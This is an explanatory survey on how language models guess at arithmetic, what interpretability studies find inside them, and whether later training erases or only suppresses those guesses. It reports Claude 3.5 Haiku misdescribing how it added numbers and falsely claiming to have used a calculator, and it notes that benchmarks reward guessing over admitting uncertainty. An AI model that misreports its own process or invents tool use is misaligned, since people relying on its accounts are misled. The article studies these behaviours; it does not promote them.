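The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model gives to a group of answers and how often they occur. Training on cross-entropy keeps δ small because, if the model gave a group of answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

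This formula applies to the product from the worked example. If a model has learned only the product's length, its leading 28 and its final 8, 100,000 candidates remain, of which 99,999 are wrong. If the model gives them equal probability, no candidate passes the threshold, so it mislabels every valid statement, and valid statements make up half the test. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 99.998%, and the actual rate would be 99.999%.

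Admitting ignorance would avoid these errors, but text about multiplication seldom continues with "I don't know", so a model that gave this reply most of the probability would have a higher loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would not match the distribution of the training text. They conclude that these errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

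Facts and arithmetic behave alike up to this point, but the reasons for the uncertainty differ. Take the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions. No calculation can produce it, and the best possible prediction has a loss of about ln 365, or 5.9 nats. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This minimum doesn't apply to multiplication, because a rule learned from some products gives the answers to the others.

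Arithmetic errors belong to a category that Kalai and colleagues call poor models, in which the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it well. Their example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one. It needed no new facts to do this. This is the kind of improvement one would hope for from a correct procedure added late, though the comparison doesn't show how much training it took.

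Some theories of hallucination don't fit arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that could occur in the distribution of documents. If no document in that distribution contained the product of two particular numbers, a model that calculated it correctly would count as hallucinating. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by classifying statements as valid or erroneous.

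Kalai and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to unlearning why guesses survive post-training. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. If developers train their models to do well on such tests, they reward guessing. A guess that survives post-training is therefore not by itself evidence that unlearning failed.

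### Imitating writers who had more information

Another version of the problem arises when the model continues its own text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is then trained on records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which is always the prize.

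If this model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, because the chosen box always held the prize in its data, but the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion because the model treats its own choice as evidence about something that only the expert knew. To avoid this, the model would have to treat its own actions differently from what it observes.

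They apply this to language models, where the hidden information might be a writer's intentions. A result the writer got from a calculator is similar. In the training text, the digits after "is" usually come from someone who had the result, and the sentences that follow rely on it. A model that guesses the digits may continue in the same way, building on a wrong number as if someone had worked it out. The results from Gambardella and colleagues suggest that this explanation is incomplete, since their models predicted the last digit better when given the correct earlier digits than when they generated their own, although the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones.

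The parallel with arithmetic is not exact. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion disappears when the observations already contain the information that the expert used, and the question "324 times 87332" contains everything that the calculator received. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the product from the question, so the product is unavailable only to a model that can't do the calculation.

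This difference matters when developers add a calculator, because the calculator's result comes from outside the model's own predictions, so relying on it is not a delusion. A model that learned in pretraining to treat a stated product as correct, and to build the next sentence on it, could keep that habit, but it would have to take the digits from the calculator instead of guessing them.

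## What arithmetic guesses look like inside a model

If pretraining teaches a model rules for the easy parts of an answer, traces of those rules should be visible inside it. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such rules in fully trained language models and found many, mostly using problems small enough for the models to solve. But on small problems the rules usually combine to produce the right answer, which makes it harder to say what a model would have to unlearn.

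### Memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms

A memorised answer links one specific problem to its result. A heuristic responds to a property that many problems share and favours a group of answers. An algorithm is a series of steps that gives the right result for every problem in its range. One way to tell them apart is to remove part of the mechanism and see which problems the model then gets wrong.

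| Mechanism | Example for 226 − 68 | Effect of removing one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | "226 − 68 is 158" | The model fails on that problem only |
| Heuristic | "The result is between 150 and 180" | Accuracy falls on problems with that property, though other rules may still lead to the answer |
| Algorithm | Subtract column by column, borrowing where necessary | Every problem that needs the missing step goes wrong |

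Whether a method looks like an algorithm or a set of heuristics depends on which part one examines. School subtraction is an algorithm, but it relies on memorised facts about single digits. A set of heuristics can also be right on every problem in a limited range, and then only larger numbers would let someone tell it from an algorithm by its answers. Column subtraction handles longer numbers by repeating the same steps, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the thousands.

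### Finding the arithmetic in Llama 3

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and three colleagues, examines four pretrained models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. The researchers used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which both numbers and the answer each fit into one token, which for Llama means at most three digits. To find the parts of a model responsible for correct answers, they kept only problems that the model solved.

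Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from another problem. They first ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activation of a single component with the saved one. If the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose, the component mattered for the calculation. They repeated this for each component and averaged the effects over many pairs of problems.

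Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Only a few heads mattered. They copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20.

The researchers call these components the arithmetic circuit. To check that they had found enough of it, they replaced the activity of everything else with its average over many problems and looked at the score that the model still gave to the correct answer. With s for that score divided by the highest score of any token, the circuit's faithfulness is

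(s for the circuit − s with every component averaged) ÷ (s for the whole model − s with every component averaged).

Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations, but this isn't the share of problems that the circuit alone solves. If a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the right one, the model gets the problem wrong, yet faithfulness stays close to 1.

An MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the token's representation, scaled by a single number called its activation. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. The important neurons differ between operations, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

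### One subtraction, many rules

Most of the important neurons respond to simple patterns. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits. Some also respond when the two numbers are equal, and in division, some favour a small set of unrelated results.

When a model processes "226 − 68 =", one neuron in the first layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, where later neurons combine it. A neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for example because 226 is even. These often supply information to later layers rather than favouring particular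 answers directly.

A few rules of this kind can be enough to single out an answer. For example, 31 numbers fit a rule that favours results from 150 to 180. Only 158, 168 and 178 also fit a rule that favours results ending in 8. Of these, only 158 fits a third rule, for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model adds up scores instead of crossing out candidates, so it can often find the answer even if one rule is missing.

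The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most fit the heuristic's pattern. This test is loose for broad patterns. For example, half of all problems have an even first number, so about 50% of a neuron's top problems would fit that pattern even if the neuron had no connection to evenness.

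### Removing the heuristics

Two ablations provide stronger evidence than the labels. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one heuristic type, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that don't, all of which it had solved before. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It fell less on the other problems. The researchers say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons miss part of the pattern they are supposed to detect and because several unrelated heuristics support every answer.

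In the second ablation, they took a single problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and switched off neurons belonging to those heuristics. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. One can therefore predict from a problem's numbers alone which neurons its answer depends on.

They also compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. Wrong answers seem to come from the same rules as right ones, when those rules support the correct answer too weakly.

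This is a problem for Dietz and Klakow. The study deliberately looked at problems that Llama 3 8B gets right, and with numbers up to 300 the model gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. If later training erased these "incorrect" heuristics without replacing them, the model would lose most of its ability to do arithmetic with small numbers.

### Heuristics during pretraining

Pythia-6.9B is useful for studying when heuristics form because its developers published copies of it from throughout pretraining. Nikankin and colleagues examined it every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000.

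Some of the final heuristic neurons were already in place at the first of these checkpoints, and their number grew steadily. At the earlier checkpoints, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had displaced an earlier, different method. They suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them, "potentially overfitting" to them.

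That sounds much like the third step of Dietz and Klakow's argument. But Pythia was never given a better method, so we can't tell from the study whether its heuristics would have interfered with one. Pythia also didn't become good at arithmetic. At the end of training, it solved 30% of the additions, 27% of the multiplications and 4% of the subtractions. It solved 75% of the divisions, but half of the division problems had the answer 0.

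### The same neurons in code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the analysis on three Llama 3 models with problems written as symbols, Python code or short stories. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, but accuracy varied a great deal. These are the results for all 2,520 multiplications in their set, none of which has an answer above 999:

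| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

The researchers then took multiplications that Llama 3 8B solved in another format but got wrong when written in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed 80 to 85% of the failures, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states.

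Part of the repair may have happened only because copying these neurons' activity also copied the answer, since many of them respond to the result itself. The table is easier to interpret. The same model often gets a multiplication right in code and wrong in symbols, so whether a heuristic is right depends on the context.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent each number as both a position on a line and angles on several circles, which together form a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number a corresponds to nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T.

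This lets a model add numbers by adding turns, as in the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, on the circle with period 10, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, so the answer must end in 5. On the circle with period 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn, which fits both 95 and 195. The position on the line distinguishes the two.

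In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads brings the helices for the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations for the first number with a fitted helix. At the best layer, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. But they couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, and the helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other models. They write that this way of adding "could be one method of an ensemble".

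GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. Its mistakes are consistent with this pattern. It got about a fifth of the sums wrong, and of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which suggests that missed carries were not the cause.

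### Two paths in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The study uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers build a replacement model in which more interpretable components imitate the MLPs. They then trace how its features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, lead to an answer. They check the result by changing features and seeing how the model responds.

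Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths. A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. An exact path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The answer needs both the rough path, which is a heuristic, and the lookup, which is a memorised fact about single digits.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this school method. They explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses an algorithm or a guess.

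The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model uses it to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Removing such a feature to stop bad guesses in large sums could therefore damage predictions in many kinds of text.

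In the same study, Claude came closer to a pure guess when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation, but they say their method may have missed one.

### Whether these accounts conflict

For the most part, these studies describe different levels of the same process. The helix is a way of representing numbers, and a heuristic describes when a neuron responds. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 can respond to all results ending in 5, and one that reads the line can respond to a range. The rough and exact paths in Claude divide the work in a similar way. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, also found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and could change one digit of an answer by intervening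 on its group.

Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models learn an algorithm for addition from general text. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied three more operations and larger numbers, regard periodic features as one part of a looser mechanism. Both could be right about different models, since the helix account is strongest for GPT-J and the heuristics account is based mainly on Llama. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows for heuristics and exact calculation in the same model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as still missing.

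For the unlearning argument, where the method stops working matters more than what it is called. Satariyan and colleagues, whose small network learned to carry properly, suggest that the large models behaved differently because their training data never required them to carry systematically. A model can do well without systematic carrying if most of the sums in its training text are short.

### When a heuristic becomes a wrong guess

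A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, but that digit depends on whether the columns to its right produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models look only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, because the middle digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that ignores them has to guess between 3 and 4.

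They calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits is ambiguous. That figure assumes all 19 sums are equally common, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, the ambiguous sum. If the model guesses at random for those pairs, the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, and their errors were concentrated where the rule would be expected to fail.

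With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous. By the same count, the rule's accuracy drops to 88%. The numbers are the same length as before, but one column is often not enough to determine the carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three ten-digit numbers in *The Shape of Addition*. It got 86% of the digits right, which would make only about one sum in five entirely correct if errors were independent. The researchers argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down, so it makes mistakes when the quantity is close to a whole number. For the first digit of 147 + 255, the quantity is 1.02, because 47 + 55 = 102, and an estimate that is slightly too low loses the carry. For 147 + 293 it is 1.40, so the same small error would not change the carry.

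The researchers estimated a typical error of 0.05 for Qwen. With an error of that size, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time and almost never in 147 + 293. A wrong guess was mostly correct arithmetic with one unreliable part, the carry. When the researchers combined column sums read from the model's activations with the true carries, 96% of the digits were right, compared with 87% when they also read the carries from the model.

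Multiplication goes wrong with much smaller numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems and made them answer immediately. Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of the problems with two two-digit numbers but only 2.6% of those with two three-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of the three-digit problems, and its wrong answers were only 1.1% off on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Llama and Gemma did not show this pattern.

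Qwen's wrong products seem to come from rules that are correct but incomplete. The products are about the right size and often correctly even or odd, but the rules don't determine the exact digits. Heuristics don't start to fail at a fixed number of digits. For addition, the point depends on the carries and on how many numbers are added, while for multiplication, small models already fail often at two digits. The neuron studies only cover answers of up to three digits, so assuming that the same neurons produce the guesses for a product like 324 × 87332 is an extrapolation.

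A model can also lean towards a wrong answer and still write the right one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9. They also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate step, because the context showed that a multiplication followed, and the model wrote 27. It had evidently learned when not to write the first result, though nobody measured how much training that took.

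## Whether later training removes a guess or only covers it

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes 27 for (4 + 5) * 3, some of its features still push it towards 9, but the output doesn't show this. A correct answer therefore can't settle step 3 of Dietz and Klakow's argument, that guesses remain in a model after its developers add a correct procedure. Testing this step requires looking inside the model or finding a situation in which an old guess would show in the output.

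### What can happen to a guess

Suppose a model has learned to guess products like 324 × 87332, and its developers then train it to use a calculator. The rules behind the guess could end up in one of four states.

| Outcome | What happens to the old rules | Effect of switching off their neurons | Retraining the model to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | The weights no longer contain them | No guess is left to remove | As slow as in a model that never guessed |
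| Suppressed | They stay in the weights but no longer affect the answer | The answer stays the same | Fast |
| Bypassed | They still push towards the guess, but the calculator's digits outweigh them | The correct answer becomes more probable | Fast |
| Reused | They become part of the new procedure | The new procedure gets worse | Fast |

A model could plausibly reuse a guess after learning a correct method. For example, a rough sense of how large a product should be could help it notice that it had sent the calculator the wrong number.

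The last two columns describe two of the three usual tests, ablation and relearning speed. The third is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity from a model's activations. If a probe can still read the old guess while the model writes the calculator's digits, training hasn't erased it. But a probe can also find information that has no effect on the output, so probing can't distinguish the other three outcomes. A relearning test needs a control, because a model may quickly learn a simple behaviour it never had before.

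Only a bypassed guess still competes with the calculator when the model answers. Suppressing or erasing a guess may have taken extra training time, but it adds no work once training ends. The IGC experiment could not have erased any guesses, because Dietz and Klakow froze Llama's weights. Training could also bypass one rule in a model while suppressing or erasing another.

### Old mechanisms after finetuning

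The idea that finetuning leaves old mechanisms in place goes back to studies from 2022 to 2024. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers on tasks with artificial strings of letters, such as counting how often a given letter occurs. They then finetuned the models to count only the letter b. In some versions of the finetuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 1.

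Models that had little practice counting b in pretraining usually learned this shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. They also seemed to lose the ability to count a. But when finetuning had used a low learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability, and a probe could often still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues describe the small change made by finetuning as a "wrapper" around the old skill.

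The researchers also retrained the models to count a. Even in the slowest case this took about 3,000 steps, while a control model that had learned to count only b in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. In a second experiment, they took models that write children's stories and finetuned them to avoid plot twists. After one version of this finetuning, 12% of the stories had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining raised that to 56%. A control model whose pretraining data had no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps.

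By the definitions above, this is suppression. But the skill that survived was correct, and the models learned the bad rule, "count a and add 1", during finetuning. More practice with b in pretraining helped them avoid the bad rule, as long as the finetuning data contained some exceptions to the pattern.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) studies a case closer to an unwanted guess, although in image classifiers. The researchers trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object, 60% of which had an added box whose position indicated the correct class. They then finetuned the classifier on 2,500 photographs without boxes.

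The finetuned classifier correctly labelled 76% of photographs without boxes, so it had learned to recognise the objects. But when the researchers put boxes back in random positions, accuracy fell to 24%. When they swapped the photographs and left the boxes where they were, the classifier gave the class that the box indicated 83% of the time, so it was still using the old rule after training on data in which that rule was useless.

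A finetuning method designed to remove the rule did much better. It moved the weights away from the old solution and penalised differences between the classifier's activations for images with and without boxes. Accuracy with random boxes rose to 73%, and with swapped photographs the classifier followed the box only 9% of the time, which is about chance level. A high learning rate could also remove the rule, but it risked damaging useful features.

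This only partly supports step 3. The finetuning images contained no boxes, so the classifier was never penalized for following them. Calculator training does include questions that trigger the model's guesses, and a guess that changes an answer usually makes it wrong. The result applies better to questions that the later training left out, where an old rule could survive because nothing corrected it.

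Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) report an example of reuse in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They told Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. The model was right 66% of the time. Two versions with extra finetuning on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although that finetuning did not include this task.

Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads that fully accounted for the original model's performance. With only those heads, the finetuned models were 72 to 73% accurate, which is nearly nine tenths of their full accuracy. The finetuned models used 175 heads, including most of the original 72. Finetuning had improved the old mechanism and added to it. The researchers also copied activations from a finetuned model into the original, which made the original more accurate. That would be unlikely to work if finetuning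 had replaced the old mechanism with a new one.

The same could happen to arithmetic heuristics, since many of them are correct, though limited. If a model learns to multiply step by step, it still has to add small numbers at each step, and it already has rules for that.

### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Whether a model suppresses or erases something it has learned may depend on how long its developers keep training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure in the same models. They used an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of six equivalent expressions, much as one idea can be worded in several ways. They pretrained the models on the full grammar, then finetuned them on text that used only three of the six.

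At first, half of the expressions the models chose were ones that had been deleted from the new text. That share soon fell to almost zero. The researchers then compared the models' activations for pairs of sequences that were identical except that one used a kept expression and the other a deleted one with the same meaning. The activations stayed nearly identical after the models stopped writing the deleted expressions, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, a model given a deleted expression in its input could still use it to predict what came next.

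Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move in training. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each step roughly as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction is random, they partly cancel out and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore

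d/η for consistent steps, and (d/η)² for random ones.

At a tenth of the learning rate, a change from consistent steps should take 10 times as long, and one from random steps 100 times as long. The researchers tried three learning rates. Suppression of the old expressions followed the first pattern, and loss of the model's representations of them followed the second. This fits their view that the training data push a model to stop producing the old expressions, but that only accumulated noise removes its representations of them. Weight decay can speed up this removal, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can delay or prevent it.

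They found the same order of events in a small model that they pretrained on English and French and then finetuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. It recovered French immediately if the researchers brought French text back before the deterioration, but relearned it far more slowly if they did so afterwards. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder models, which they finetuned to change formatting habits, the two stages were separate only in some cases.

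If arithmetic guesses behave the same way, an ordinary post-training run would suppress them long before it erased them. Some might never be erased, because the features that produce them have other uses. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude also helps to predict years in journal references, so training on ordinary text would tend to preserve it. The comparison is limited because Luo and colleagues took options away from their models without teaching them a new procedure, and they studied only supervised finetuning, not RL.

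### A lost skill that came back

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large model recovered tool calling, a skill its developers would have liked to keep. The model, Goedel-Prover-V2, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers built it by finetuning the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The finetuning lowered the model's score on a set of tool-calling tests from 89.4% to 4.6%.

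Chung and colleagues then trained the specialised model on 100 records of proofs in which a model searched a library of theorems. Its score rose to 83.8%, even though the tests used quite different tools, such as weather services and databases, and a different call format. Training on 1,000 or 18,000 records did no better.

The researchers argue that the finetuning suppressed tool calling without destroying it. If the model were relearning the skill from scratch, they would expect more data to help and the skill not to transfer to other tools. The inference is reasonable, but they had no control model that had never learned to call tools. They also chose the 100 records for quality and trained on each one 128 times. Qwen3-32B itself generated the tool-calling part of each record, which may have made the old skill especially easy to bring back.

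The recovery was also incomplete, as the retrained model regained the ability to call tools but much less of the ability to tell when not to. When none of the available tools was useful, Qwen3-32B correctly called none 80% of the time. The retrained model did so only 22% of the time, probably because every record it had trained on included a tool call.

In this case the suppressed behaviour was a useful skill, and the specialised model lost it by accident. A guess might be just as easy to bring back, but that alone wouldn't mean it had done harm while it was suppressed.

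None of these studies applied the tests to arithmetic. A researcher could find the heuristic neurons in a model, as Nikankin and colleagues did in Llama 3 8B, then train the model to use a calculator and switch off the same neurons. The model would have been bypassing the old heuristics if its answers with the calculator became more certain, and reusing them if those answers became less accurate.

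### Probable answers in reasoning models

Old guesses might also show in a model's mistakes. A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, so a model that follows them reliably should do equally well on likely and unlikely messages, while one that partly guesses should do better on the likely ones.

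In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that language models did better on probable messages, which they attributed to pretraining. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason step by step. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

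Task frequency affected o1 less than earlier models. On easy messages, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the much more common shift of 13, and a gap appeared only with less probable messages. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens. The extra tokens could mean that a habit of using first letters interfered, or just that the model had had less practice with second letters.

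The effect of probable answers is harder to explain by lack of practice, because the decoding steps are the same however probable the answer is. It doesn't have to be a leftover that training failed to remove, since favouring likely text makes sense when the decoding is unreliable. Suppose the decoded letters fit an unusual word three times better than a common one, but the common word is ten times as frequent. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 10 to 3 for the common word. If the letters fit the unusual word a thousand times better, the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour. The preference for common words is the same in both cases, but it decides the answer only when the evidence is weak. A calculator's result should be strong evidence, if the model has learned to treat it that way.

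McCoy and colleagues think the bias could enter when o1 generates its reasoning or when it selects between lines of reasoning. They couldn't tell which because they couldn't see the reasoning. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of these tests on newer reasoning models, so the figures describe a system from September 2024.

Newer work on ciphers covers smaller or older models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings offered no evidence for any of the 26 shifts, but each model clearly favoured some, and the preferences differed between models. The models therefore had default guesses, but the test doesn't measure how easily real evidence would override them.

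*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that adds an explicit strategy to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because the strategy included the step of continuing from z to a. The models' weights did not change, so whatever lowered their accuracy on uncommon shifts did not stop them from following a better procedure in the prompt.

### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

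A guess that persists in a reasoning model might determine the answer early, leaving the written steps with little effect on it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At different points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations, or cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. They also had another model read the text so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

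On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began close to chance and improved gradually. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

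In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), several families of reasoning models usually switched suddenly from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often within one step. The steps after the switch did not change the answer's probability, and cutting them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. However, the switch came after some reasoning, and the temporary guesses before it did not determine the outcome.

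*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports stronger evidence that models don't have the answer early. When researchers stopped a model after its first step, it had the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems it solved when allowed to finish, and its accuracy rose step by step. This probably differs from the result for recall questions because a model can retrieve a fact at once but may need the intermediate results of a calculation.

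An early answer can also be right. If DeepSeek-R1 has already learned the fact it is asked for, there is nothing to unlearn. To support step 3, a study would have to find cases where the early answer is wrong, the written steps lead to the right one, and the model gives the early answer anyway.

The choice to use a tool can come early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from reasoning models' activations whether the models would call a tool, sometimes before they had written anything. Changing the activations along the direction that encoded the choice reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. The experiment doesn't show whether this early tendency comes from pretraining or from later training in tool use.

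### When a model and its tool disagree

The most direct behavioural test of step 3 is a case where a correct result from a tool conflicts with the model's own answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined more than 32,000 solutions by open models that their developers had trained with RL to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. One problem asks for the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

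Between 40 and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's result. In more than half of these conflicts, the model followed its reasoning. For every model and test, the model ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of the wrong solutions. These figures cover only wrong solutions, so they don't measure how often a model ignores a correct tool result overall.

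*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes milder forms of the same behaviour. Reasoning models often worked through long calculations in text before running any code, then checked the code's result the same way. An old method seems to persist here beside a better one, but it is written step-by-step reasoning, which post-training strengthens, rather than the immediate guess that Dietz and Klakow have in mind.

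The behaviour also seems easy to change. Xu and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the code it was writing. If the probability was high, they inserted an instruction to trust the result. Otherwise, they inserted an instruction to think again. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points without any training.

Other models make the opposite mistake and accept a tool's wrong answer to a problem they can solve without it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool that ran code, then falsified the numbers it returned. They multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The models solved 85% of the problems on average without the tool. When the tool's output was falsified, they gave its wrong number on 33.5% of the problems they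 could otherwise solve. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano.

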